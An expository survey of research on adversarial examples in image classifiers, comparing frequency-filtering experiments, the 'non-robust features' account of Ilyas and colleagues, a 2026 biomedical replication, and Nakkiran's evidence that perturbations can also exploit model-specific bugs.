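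One filter was low-pass and deleted every wave more than 11 cycles from the centre of the spectrum, leaving about 37% of the waves. The other deleted each wave with a probability of 10%. Jo and Bengio made this random selection once for each colour and applied it to all the images. They judged from sample images that people could still recognise the objects after either filter, although both left visible artefacts.

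They then trained networks of 92 and 200 layers on each version and tested them on all the versions. These are the error rates for the 200-layer network:

| Training images | Unfiltered test images | Low-pass test images | Randomly filtered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| Low-pass | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% |
| All three versions | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% |

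The error rate of the network trained on ordinary images more than quadrupled when the images lost detail that a viewer hardly misses. The largest gap, 28 points, came from training on randomly filtered images and testing on low-pass ones. A 92-layer network, more than twice as deep, performed almost the same. It had the same 28-point gap, and its error on low-pass images after training on ordinary images was 25.75%.

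A network trained on the low-pass images misclassified only 7.07% of them, so they still contained nearly all the information needed for classification. It was also almost as accurate on unfiltered images as the network trained on those. In this experiment, fine detail added about one percentage point of accuracy, but the network trained on unfiltered images did badly without it.

Jo and Bengio's evidence does not fully support their conclusion that deep networks tend to learn surface statistics and not higher-level concepts. A network can fail on filtered images because it relied on the waves the filter removed, or because the filter's artefacts are unfamiliar. The random filter doubled the error rate even though it removed only a tenth of the waves, spread over all frequencies, so unfamiliarity probably caused some of the added errors. Training on all three versions reduced the gap to about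 two points. Jo and Bengio consider this a superficial fix, like training against one particular attack, and think that altering the images in some other way might open a new gap.

They repeated the experiment on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, with a much stricter low-pass filter that kept only about 6% of the waves. The 200-layer network's error rose from 1.88% to 8.31%, a much smaller increase than on CIFAR-10. Digits are mostly large, simple shapes, so a classifier can recognise them from coarse detail alone.

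### Whether fine detail predicts the class

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 test images into a low-frequency component, containing frequencies up to 12 cycles per image, and a high-frequency component containing the rest. For eight images, a network with ordinary training correctly classified the original and the high-frequency component, which people can barely see, but misclassified the low-frequency component, which looks almost the same as the original.

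The eight images show that this can happen, but Wang and colleagues selected them, so the images don't show how often it does. Each low-frequency component is also a kind of adversarial example, because it looks like the original and changes the prediction. Wang and colleagues derive a trade-off between accuracy and robustness from this. A network that classifies an image correctly but changes its answer when the fine detail is removed can't be robust on that image against changes large enough to remove the detail. This follows almost directly from the definition of robustness, and it leaves open whether another network could do better.

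In a further experiment they trained networks on only one component, rescaled to the usual range of pixel values, and tested them on original images. The radius in the table is the boundary between the two components, in cycles:

| Radius | Trained on low frequencies | Trained on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

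Random guessing would give 10%. All eight networks classified at least 93% of their own training images correctly, so the ones trained on high frequencies had learned something, but almost none of what they learned worked on original images. Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between low frequencies and labels generalises much better. They suggest that this is why a normally trained network learns low frequencies first. After one pass through the data, their network already classified about 40% of the training images correctly from the waves within 4 cycles of the centre.

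High frequencies contain more information about the class than the right-hand column might suggest. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) got a very different result by filtering the training and test images in the same way. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a network trained and tested on severely high-pass filtered images reached about 50% accuracy, using detail so faint that Yin and colleagues had to rescale the images to make it visible. With severe low-pass filtering, which left little more than blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30%. Both results are far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, though comparing them with each other means little because the two filters don't remove equal amounts of detail.

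The different test images can account for the contradiction. In the earlier invented example, the fine direction has class means of +0.2 and −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose now that the coarse direction has a standard deviation of 10 and is unrelated to the class. A linear classifier trained on images with the coarse direction filtered out gives the fine direction a weight of 20 and is right 97.7% of the time on filtered images. The coarse direction was always zero during training, so its weight stayed at its random starting value, say 1. On unfiltered images, the fine direction still adds about 4 to the score of the right class, but the coarse direction adds a random number with a standard deviation of 10. Accuracy falls to 65%, although the fine direction is as informative as before.

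Real networks are not linear, but Wang and colleagues' high-frequency networks faced the same difficulty. The clearest sign is their result at radius 4, where the filter removes only 49 of the 1,024 waves in each colour. That should leave most outlines in place, yet accuracy on the original images was just 20%. A lack of information about the class is unlikely to explain such low accuracy.

The datasets could also be responsible, since Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and Yin and colleagues used ImageNet. In *On the Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks under High and Low*, Yedla and Dubey (2020) trained a network on the original CIFAR-10 images and tested it on filtered ones. Its accuracy was 94.95% on the originals but 14% with one of the high-pass filters. They then trained a new network with a filtered copy of every image added to the training set, choosing the type and strength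 of filter at random. This network reached 85% on the same high-pass test images, and its accuracy on the originals was only one point lower than the first network's. High-pass CIFAR-10 images therefore contain plenty of information about the class, although these filters fade frequencies out gradually and so keep more coarse detail than a sharp cut-off does.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy | What the score measures |
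|---|---|---|---|
| High-pass CIFAR-10 (Wang and colleagues) | Original | 9–20% | Whether a classifier built on fine detail still works when coarse detail returns |
| High-pass ImageNet (Yin and colleagues) | High-pass | About 50% | Whether fine detail is enough to predict the class |
| Original CIFAR-10 (Yedla and Dubey) | High-pass | 14% | Whether an ordinary network copes without coarse detail |
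| Original and filtered CIFAR-10 (Yedla and Dubey) | High-pass | 85% | Whether a network can learn to use fine detail when coarse detail is missing |

Measuring how well a classifier can predict the label from fine detail requires training and testing it on images with the same filter. This doesn't show how much an ordinary network uses that detail when coarse detail is also available. Removing the fine detail from an ordinary network's test images, as Jo and Bengio did, gives better evidence of that, although the network's unfamiliarity with such images complicates the test.

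A high score on high-pass images also does not prove that the network used patterns unrelated to the object. Filtering tests whether patterns are high-frequency, not whether they are meaningless to people. Edges consist largely of high frequencies, as Yedla and Dubey point out, so a high-pass image can contain the outline of a cat at very low contrast, which a person might recognise if someone increased the contrast.

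### Fragile features at other frequencies

Adversarial perturbations contain low frequencies as well as high ones, so blurring an image does not fully remove them. Several researchers have proposed JPEG compression as a defence because it discards fine detail, but it fails for the same reason, according to Yin and colleagues. They ran PGD against a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, took the Fourier transform of the resulting perturbations, and found the energy spread about evenly over all frequencies. The perturbations had a lot of high-frequency energy compared with a photograph, but they also had plenty at low frequencies.

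They also tested the frequencies one at a time. They added a single wave with an ℓ2 length of 4 to each of 1,000 test images and recorded the error rate for every possible wave. That length is eight times the budget that Ilyas and colleagues use. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies, so an attacker who had to avoid high frequencies would still find perturbations that work.

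Wang and colleagues tried to protect a standard convolutional network by weakening its response to fine detail, but this helped little. The first layer of such a network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, over the image. If neighbouring weights in a kernel are similar, the layer responds weakly to fine detail. Adversarially trained networks tend to have such smooth kernels, so Wang and colleagues smoothed the standard network's kernels by adding to each weight the sum of its neighbours. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%, while accuracy against PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 rose only from 0.3% to 8.6%. Adversarial training gave 70.7% on unaltered images and 40.3% against PGD. The smoothed network had no further training, which probably explains some of the lost accuracy.

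How much a low-pass constraint improves robustness depends on the dataset. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) penalized networks during training for giving different outputs on an image and its low-pass copy. On SVHN, the best result was 41% accuracy against PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of penalty gave no robustness. Bernhard and colleagues connect this difference to how widely useful information is spread over the spectrum, which is more widely on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN. Networks trained on filtered images kept their accuracy under much stricter low-pass filtering on SVHN than on CIFAR-10.

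Their transfer experiments are also evidence against a purely high-frequency explanation. Perturbations made for an ordinary network also fooled networks trained on high-pass images, whose accuracy fell to about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on SVHN. Perturbations made for a high-pass network became less effective against the ordinary one as the filter removed more low frequencies, so an ordinary network is hard to fool through the highest frequencies alone. When Bernhard and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on low-pass images, the perturbations consisted mainly of low frequencies, which were the ones that network used.

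In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) similarly found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. They took the Fourier transform of the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels, which measures how strongly the output responds to each frequency.

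Adversarial training moves a network's sensitivity towards the low frequencies. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against their adversarially trained network had a spectrum much like that of natural images. The network also resisted noise and blur better than a standard one, but coped less well with fog and reduced contrast, which mainly alter low frequencies. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions, averaged over five strengths:

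| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |

Frequency explains only part of these results. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added random noise that had the same average power as the fog at every frequency. The network's accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Random noise and fog can have identical power spectra and still look quite different, because the spectrum leaves out how the waves line up. Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, where most of the content of natural images lies.

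### Texture, background and compression

Local texture is one likely source of class differences in natural images. Yin and colleagues cite the hypothesis of Geirhos and colleagues (2019) that networks trained on photographs classify them largely by small-scale patterns such as fur or bark. Texture predicts the class well in ordinary photographs, but weather or digital processing easily distorts it. People can see fur, so this useful and possibly fragile feature isn't hidden from them.

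Backgrounds are another source. Jo and Bengio describe experiments by Pinto and colleagues, who placed computer-generated objects in unlikely settings, such as a car floating at an angle above a field, and suggested that vision algorithms may rely heavily on the background. But a background is usually large and coarse, so relying on it could cause mistakes in unusual scenes without making a network easy to fool with tiny changes.

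Cameras and file formats can also leave faint regular patterns in an image. If most pictures of one class came from a particular source, that source's patterns would predict the label despite having nothing to do with the object. Yin and colleagues cite an artificial example in which Jacobsen and colleagues encoded the label of each MNIST image in the position of a single pixel. Networks trained on these images did badly once the pixel was removed.

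None of these experiments establishes that camera or compression traces supply class differences in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 images are so small that shrinking the original photographs probably removed much of the sensor-level detail. There is good evidence, however, that standard networks are sensitive to compression. In Yin and colleagues' tests, JPEG compression lowered the accuracy of the standard CIFAR-10 network from 96.3% to 80.1%, but that of the adversarially trained network only from 87.3% to 85.4%. The standard network evidently depends on detail that compression removes or alters, but that detail could just as well be the object's texture as a trace of the camera.

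### Biomedical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) looked for non-robust features in five of the small medical image datasets that make up MedMNIST: PathMNIST (microscope images of tissue), PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), OctMNIST (scans of the retina), OrganSMNIST (CT slices of organs) and BreastMNIST (ultrasound). They reduced every image to 32 by 32 pixels.

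To isolate non-robust features, they borrowed a method from Ilyas and colleagues:

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Take each training image that it classifies correctly, and pick a target class at random.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4 brightness steps out of 255, until the network returns the target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class. To a specialist, it looks like an ordinary image with a random label.
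5. Train a new network from scratch on these images only, and test it on original images with their correct labels.

The visible content has no systematic relation to the new labels, so anything the second network learns about the true classes should come from the perturbations. Mouton and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, so that common diagnoses don't dominate. The second network scored 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. It also scored well above chance on the other three datasets. Doubling the budget to 8 steps raised scores slightly on some datasets and lowered them by more on others, but they remained well above chance.

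For comparison, Mouton and colleagues trained networks to rely mainly on robust features. They used a form of adversarial training called TRADES, whose loss is

cross-entropy(y, f(x)) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x+δ) )

The first term penalises wrong predictions on unaltered images. The second, weighted by β, penalises any difference between the predicted probabilities before and after the worst perturbation. They set β to 5 and searched over training settings for every type of network, which makes it less likely that one type did worse only because it was poorly tuned.

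They then tested the networks on artificially corrupted versions of the images, with changes such as noise, blur, altered contrast and JPEG compression, and against AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks. The balanced accuracies for two of the datasets were:

| Dataset and training | Unaltered | Corrupted | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, standard | 88.55% | 24.89% | 0% |
| PathMNIST, adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
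| OctMNIST, standard | 82.90% | 27.72% | 0% |
| OctMNIST, adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

Discouraging non-robust features lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 percentage points across the five datasets. On corrupted images, the adversarially trained networks did better on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST, sometimes by a wide margin. OctMNIST has four classes, so the standard network's accuracy of 27.72% is hardly better than guessing.

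The networks trained on non-robust features alone also did much worse on corrupted images, where most scored only slightly above chance. Mouton and colleagues take this as a sign that non-robust features also caused the standard networks' drop in accuracy. That is plausible, but it does not easily explain PneumoniaMNIST, where the network trained only on non-robust features still performed well on corrupted images. A feature that an adversary can reverse with a tiny, carefully chosen change may survive ordinary noise or blur, just as the average of many weak features survives random shifts.

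The large benefit on corrupted images may also depend on which corruptions the test includes. In Yin and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised average accuracy over 15 corruptions only from 77% to 81%, because it improved accuracy on noise and blur but reduced it on fog and contrast. Mouton and colleagues also note that all their corruptions were artificial, and that training on altered images might have narrowed the gap between their two kinds of network. Such training worked better than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of transformations to the training images, raised average accuracy on the corrupted images to 86%. It also slightly raised accuracy on unaltered images, from 96.3% to 96.9%.

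## The view that perturbations carry real evidence about the class

Mouton and colleagues borrowed their test from Ilyas and colleagues, who designed it to support the broader claim that ordinary classifiers are easy to fool because they have learned the data well. On this view, a perturbation alters patterns that distinguish the classes, and people call it noise only because they can't see those patterns.

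### Why a classifier would use invisible patterns

People treat a cat's ears as evidence that it is a cat, but not a faint speckle in its fur. In the lecture slides *Are All Features Created Equal?*, Mądry argues that this distinction is only the human perspective. A network in training receives arrays of numbers with arbitrary labels, which could as well be "tap" and "toc" as "dog" and "cat". If the speckle predicts "cat" as well as the ears do, nothing in standard training favours the ears. The requirement that tiny pixel changes shouldn't matter comes from people and isn't part of the loss.

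In a blog post about their paper, Ilyas and colleagues make the same point with a story about blind aliens who spend their lives sorting small images into ten categories that mean nothing to them. The aliens find a human paper on adversarial examples, in which a network classifies a "2" as a "4" after a little noise is added. They immediately recognise the noise as a pattern that marks a 4, and are puzzled that humans think the two images are the same.

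Earlier explanations mostly treated adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or by overfitting to a limited training set. Engstrom and colleagues describe the disagreement as a choice between two worlds. In one, the classifier has put a large weight on a feature that doesn't predict the class of new images, and the attacker exploits that mistake. In the other, the feature does predict the class, and the attacker reverses it. Better training methods and more data should gradually remove vulnerability that comes only from mistakes, but if it comes from useful features, a classifier can be free of such mistakes and still be easy to fool.

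Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that if a standard network relies on patterns people can't perceive, an accurate explanation of its prediction has to include those patterns, and people won't understand it. An explanation that shows only ears and whiskers leaves out part of what the network used. Getting explanations that are both readable and accurate therefore requires changing how the network is trained.

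None of this shows that such patterns exist in real images. To test whether they do, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt standard training sets so that only some of the features agreed with the labels, then trained new networks on them in the usual way.

### The robustified training set

Nobody has a list of the robust features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a stand-in. They treated the numbers that its penultimate layer produces for an image x, written g(x), as the features the network uses. To make a new version of, say, a frog image, they:

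1. Recorded g(x) for the frog.
2. Picked another training image at random, regardless of its class. Suppose it shows a truck.
3. Changed the truck's pixels in small steps to bring its penultimate-layer numbers as close as possible to the frog's. In symbols, they minimised ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂ over the new image x_r, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. This took 1,000 steps per image on CIFAR-10 and 2,000 on Restricted ImageNet.
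4. Labelled the result "frog".

They repeated this for every training image, trained a new network on the results with standard training, and tested it on the original test images.

The random starting image is meant to remove the correlation between the labels and any feature that the adversarially trained network ignores. Such a feature should keep roughly the value it had in the starting image, here the truck. Because the starting images are unrelated to the labels, these features should be uncorrelated with the labels on average. This assumes that changing the pixels does not alter the ignored features, which Ilyas and colleagues could not guarantee.

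As a control, they built a second set in exactly the same way from a standard network. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 test images, with ℓ2 budgets:

| Training method and images | Unaltered | Attacked, ε = 0.25 | Attacked, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robustified set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
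| Standard, control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robustified set produced a network that kept about 48% accuracy at the smaller budget, compared with 4% for a network trained on the original images. The control set differs from the robustified set only in which network supplied the features, so it rules out the possibility that any set of artificially rebuilt images would have this effect.

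Weak attacks have often made networks look more robust than they are, so Ilyas and colleagues tried PGD with up to 2,500 steps and a different attack with its own loss function. Accuracy levelled off at about 48%. They also rebuilt the images from random noise instead of other photographs, which raised accuracy at the larger budget to 29.40%.

The new network is still far less robust than the adversarially trained one that supplied the features. At ε = 0.25, its accuracy was 77.33% on the robustified training images, 62.49% on robustified test images, and about 48% on ordinary test images. Roughly half of the drop is therefore the usual gap between training and test images, and the other half comes from the difference between robustified and ordinary images.

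Engstrom and colleagues present the result as a counterexample to any claim that a particular network design or training algorithm always produces vulnerable classifiers. This seems right, since changing only the data made the classifier more robust. But an adversarially trained network was used to make every robustified image, so the robustness originally came from adversarial training, through the images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that this is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. But they ruled out the crudest version, in which the images merely encode the first network's weights, by getting the same results with other network designs.

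The experiment also can't show whether the features it removed were useful. Scrambling would remove fragile patterns that predict the class as well as those that match the labels only by chance in the training set, and removing either kind would make the new network harder to fool. The control set is more suggestive. Its images tend to look like the random images they started from, so many seem mislabelled to a person, yet a network trained on them classified 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly.

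### A dog labelled "cat"

The relabelled training sets test usefulness more directly. For example, Ilyas and colleagues took a photograph of a dog from Restricted ImageNet and ran 100 steps of targeted PGD on it, with an ℓ2 budget of 3, to make a standard network classify it as "cat". Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that budget changes each value by about two of the 255 brightness steps. The photograph still shows a dog, but they labelled it "cat" and put it in a new training set.

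In Mądry's terms, the image now has the robust features of a dog and the non-robust features of a cat. Ilyas and colleagues altered every training image in this way, trained a new network on the altered set, and tested it on unaltered images.

The set has two versions. In the *randomly relabelled set*, which Mouton and colleagues copied, each image gets a target class drawn at random from all the classes, including its own. In the *class-shifted set*, the target is always the next class in the list, so dogs are labelled "cat", cats are labelled "frog", and insects, the last class, are labelled "dog".

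If the perturbations exploited only mistakes of the attacked network, the new network would learn a pattern with no relation to real cats, and that pattern would be useless on unaltered images. Ilyas and colleagues found otherwise:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Randomly relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Class-shifted | 43.7% | 64.4% |

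On CIFAR-10, networks trained on either relabelled set did far better than the 10% expected from guessing, although people would say that nearly all the training labels were wrong. Mądry also describes a version with only dogs and cats, in which each animal is labelled as the other. The network trained on it classified 78% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret than the CIFAR-10 ones because 118 of the dataset's 203 original classes are dogs. If the test images keep those proportions, a classifier that always answered "dog" would be right about 58% of the time, which makes 64.4% look unimpressive. But a network trained on the class-shifted set couldn't have learned to always answer "dog", because most of its training images were labelled "cat" and the only ones labelled "dog" showed insects.

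### Why the class-shifted set is the harder test

The random version has a weakness, which Engstrom and colleagues explain with a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If an attacker can move this feature by only 0.1, it is clearly robust. In a randomly relabelled set with these two classes, half of the images labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so the feature averages zero over them before the attack. The attack pushes each of these images slightly towards "cat", which raises the average to +0.1. The feature now agrees weakly with the label, and a network might learn from it. Good accuracy on ordinary images would then be partly due to robust features that leaked into the perturbations.

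In the class-shifted version, every image labelled "cat" is a dog, so the feature starts at −1 and the attack can raise it only to −0.9, which still indicates a dog. A network that learned from this feature would classify real cats as dogs and score close to zero. Any accuracy above chance must therefore come from something else in the image.

Ilyas and colleagues checked this reasoning by making the perturbations against an adversarially trained network. Perturbations within the same size limit rarely change that network's predictions, so they should carry little non-robust evidence for the target class. On CIFAR-10, training on the random version of these images gave 25.2% accuracy, above chance, probably because of some leakage. Training on the class-shifted version gave 5.8%, below chance, as expected if only visible features remain to learn from.

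They then tested the class-shifted networks against the shifted labels too, counting an answer as correct if it named the class after the true one:

| Network used to make the perturbations | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When the perturbations came from the adversarially trained network, the new network learned to associate visible features with the wrong labels. When they came from the standard network, it relied mostly on the invisible features, even though the visible ones also predicted the training labels. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that networks learn non-robust features even when robust ones are available, as they are in ordinary training.

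I would be careful about reading these percentages as a measure of how much ordinary networks rely on each kind of feature.

The attack alters each image until the standard network strongly favours the target class, so the invisible evidence may be much stronger in these images than in a natural photograph of a cat.

Other checks support the basic result. Networks trained on the class-shifted set reached 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, and those trained on the randomly relabelled set reached 55%. Recht and colleagues collected this newer test set to check whether years of reuse had made researchers' methods fit the original test images too closely. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Goh and Nakkiran, who had both been sceptical, each reproduced the class-shifted experiment with their own code. Nakkiran found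 that the effect survived many changes to the settings.

The results also count against some explanations based on limited data. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, a classifier is fragile because it has seen too few images. Ilyas and colleagues point out that perturbed images from that model would be useless as training examples of the target class, unless the adversary were so strong that no robust classifier could exist.

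### Why standard training might learn the fragile features first

The relabelled sets show that networks can learn non-robust features, but not why a network would favour these over visible features that predict the label just as well. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2025) offer an explanation based on how quickly a network learns each kind of feature, and prove it for an artificial kind of data.

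In their model, an image consists of P patches, each a list of d numbers. Every class y has a robust pattern u_y and a non-robust pattern v_y, and all the patterns are perpendicular to one another. Each patch contains one of the two, plus random noise:

- a robust patch is α·u_y + noise
- a non-robust patch is β·v_y + noise

Li and Li make two main assumptions about robust patterns. The first is that they are strong, with α much larger than β, and β only about as large as the noise. The second is that they are sparse, appearing in so few patches that the sum of α^τ over the robust patches is much smaller than the sum of β^τ over the non-robust ones, where τ is a constant of at least 3. In a photograph of a cat, for example, the ears might fill a few patches and faint texture the rest. The adversary's ℓ∞ budget is about the size of β, so the adversary can erase a non-robust pattern but barely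 weaken a robust one.

The classifier is a two-layer convolutional network. It compares each patch with a set of learned weight vectors, and each comparison gives a number z. The network then applies a function that is zero for negative z, grows like z³ for small positive z, and is linear for large z. It adds up the results to get a score for each class.

Li and Li first show that this network can reach almost zero training loss by using only robust patterns or only non-robust ones. The robust solution also withstands attack. The data therefore allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust, unlike in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, where high accuracy rules out robustness. Whether the classifier achieves both depends on which solution training finds.

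They then prove two theorems, which hold with high probability when d is large enough and training runs long enough:

- *Standard training* classifies all the training images correctly and almost all new ones. It also classifies new images almost perfectly when only their non-robust patterns remain. But replacing those patterns with another class's makes it wrong on almost every image.
- *Adversarial training* classifies all the training images correctly under every allowed perturbation, and almost all new images under attack. It also classifies new images almost perfectly when only their robust patterns remain.

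The damaging perturbation in the first theorem depends only on the data, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the trained network.

#### How one feature gets ahead

Let A be the weight the network has put on a class's robust pattern and B its weight on the non-robust one. Early in training, because of the z³ in the network, each step of gradient descent increases them roughly in proportion to

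A² · Σα³ and B² · Σβ³

where each sum runs over the patches that contain the pattern. Li and Li ran a simulation with 16 patches per image, one robust with α = 2 and 15 non-robust with β = 1. The sums are then 8 and 15, so the non-robust weight grows almost twice as fast from the same start, although its pattern is only half as strong in any one patch.

The squares make this lead grow. If both weights start at 0.01 and follow these rates exactly, A has only reached about 0.021 by the time B reaches 1. By then the network classifies the training images well, so the loss is small and gradient descent barely changes the weights. The network therefore never learns the robust pattern, although that pattern would have worked too.

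Adversarial training starts the same way. Once B is large enough for the attack to find the non-robust patterns, the attack erases them from the training images, and B stops growing. The attack budget in the simulation was 1.2, enough to cancel a pattern of strength 1 but only 60% of one of strength 2, so the robust weight keeps growing and eventually overtakes B. Li and Li saw this happen after about 150 of 1,000 passes through the data. Until then, the network had perfect accuracy on unaltered test examples and zero accuracy under attack.

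The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that robust patterns are sparse. If two of the 16 patches, instead of one, were robust, the sums would be 16 for the robust pattern and 14 for the non-robust one, and by the same arithmetic the robust pattern would grow faster under standard training. Li and Li give reasons to think that photographs resemble their model, but they don't measure how dense each kind of pattern is in real images.

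#### Tests on real images

They tested the prediction on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Following Ilyas and colleagues, they rebuilt images by matching the penultimate-layer activations of either a standard or an adversarially trained network, and used the results to represent non-robust and robust features respectively. They then trained new networks and tracked their accuracy on each kind of image. On all three datasets, standard training led to higher accuracy on the non-robust images, while adversarial training suppressed the learning of non-robust features and strengthened that of robust ones.

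This agrees with the theory but is a fairly weak test. A network with standard training is likely to do well on images built to match another such network, whatever the reason for their similarity. The experiment doesn't separately test whether sparsity itself puts patterns at a disadvantage. Li and Li acknowledge that their proofs cover only two-layer networks and a one-step attack, and leave deep networks and PGD to future work.

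### Other causes of vulnerability

Ilyas and colleagues say in a footnote that adversarial examples may also arise in ways other than reversing a useful feature. They cite Nakkiran's perturbations, from which a new network can't learn to classify ordinary images. In their later response, Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that such examples come purely from the dataset. A dataset may contain useful non-robust features that only some network designs can learn.

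Their claim is narrower. They expect classifiers to remain vulnerable even after researchers fix every bug, as long as the data contain useful non-robust features and training does not discourage their use.

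## The view that perturbations exploit faults of the trained model

Nakkiran tried to make adversarial examples that come only from mistakes in the classifier. His attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network succeeded on almost every image.

### Perturbations that fool only one network

Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify a picture of a dog as a plane. Planes usually appear against blue sky, so an ordinary attack may make the picture slightly bluer. That is real evidence for "plane", and it would sway other networks too. To avoid it, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design, each from different random starting weights. He then searched for a change to the image x that lowers

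L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, original class)

Here f is the network under attack and f₁ to f₁₀ are ten other networks. The first term falls as f predicts "plane" more strongly. The second penalises any change that makes the other networks less confident that the picture shows a dog. Turning the picture blue lowers the first term but raises the second, so the search favours changes that affect only f.

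He tested these perturbations on a newly trained network that had not been used to find them. He also trained another network on a class-shifted set built from them. The ℓ∞ budget was 8 brightness steps, and the ℓ2 budget was 2.5, five times the one Ilyas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training on the class-shifted set: true labels | Same network: shifted labels |
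|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| With the ten extra networks, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| With the ten extra networks, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new perturbations fooled f almost as often as ordinary ones but hardly ever fooled another network. A network trained on them learned to give visible dogs the wrong label and scored below the 10% expected from guessing. Nakkiran concludes that standard PGD finds features, but that bugs are abundant too.

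The failure to learn is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the second term rewards changes that make the picture look more like a dog to the other networks. The perturbation may therefore contain faint but genuine dog patterns, which are predictive, though not of the target class. A new network that learned them would attach them to the wrong label. The experiment still shows that, near almost any image, f has a weakness that similar networks don't share.

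Ilyas and colleagues found that networks trained on their class-shifted set relied more on the invisible patterns than on the visible content. With an ordinary ℓ∞ PGD attack, Nakkiran found the reverse, 23.7% for the patterns against 40.4% for the content, so which of the two a network relies on more depends on how the attacker makes the perturbations.

### A vulnerable classifier on data with no fragile pattern

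Nakkiran also invented a task in which the data contain no fragile correlations. Each image is a black square (every pixel at −1) or a white one (every pixel at +1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each pixel. One image in ten has the wrong label. A classifier that checks whether the average pixel value is above zero identifies the colour correctly even if an adversary changes every pixel by almost 0.9.

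Nakkiran trained an 18-layer network on 10,000 noisy images of squares, some of them mislabelled, until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then flipped the network's answer on almost every test image. A mislabelled white square differs from its correctly labelled neighbours only in its pixel noise. The network can fit both only if its score changes sharply over a tiny distance, and this sharpness lets small changes flip its answers on new images too. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

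Like Goh, he objects to Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature. He argues that any robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. One such counterpart is the robust feature plus a large multiple of some quantity that is zero in every image in the data but that an adversary can make non-zero.

### A boundary tilted along a direction of low variance

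Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already based an explanation on this kind of quantity. A classifier's *decision boundary* is the set of images for which two classes get equal scores. For a linear classifier with two features, the boundary is a straight line.

In an invented example, the horizontal feature has an average of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each class. The vertical feature has a standard deviation of 0.001 and the same distribution in both classes, so it carries no information about the label. A vertical boundary halfway between the classes has an error rate of 0.04%. Tilting the boundary by 89 degrees, to almost horizontal, raises the error rate only to 0.05%, because the data vary too little vertically for many more images to cross it. But the distance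 from an average image to the boundary shrinks from 1 to 0.017, so an adversary can change the answer with a shift one fifty-seventh as long, almost entirely along the vertical feature.

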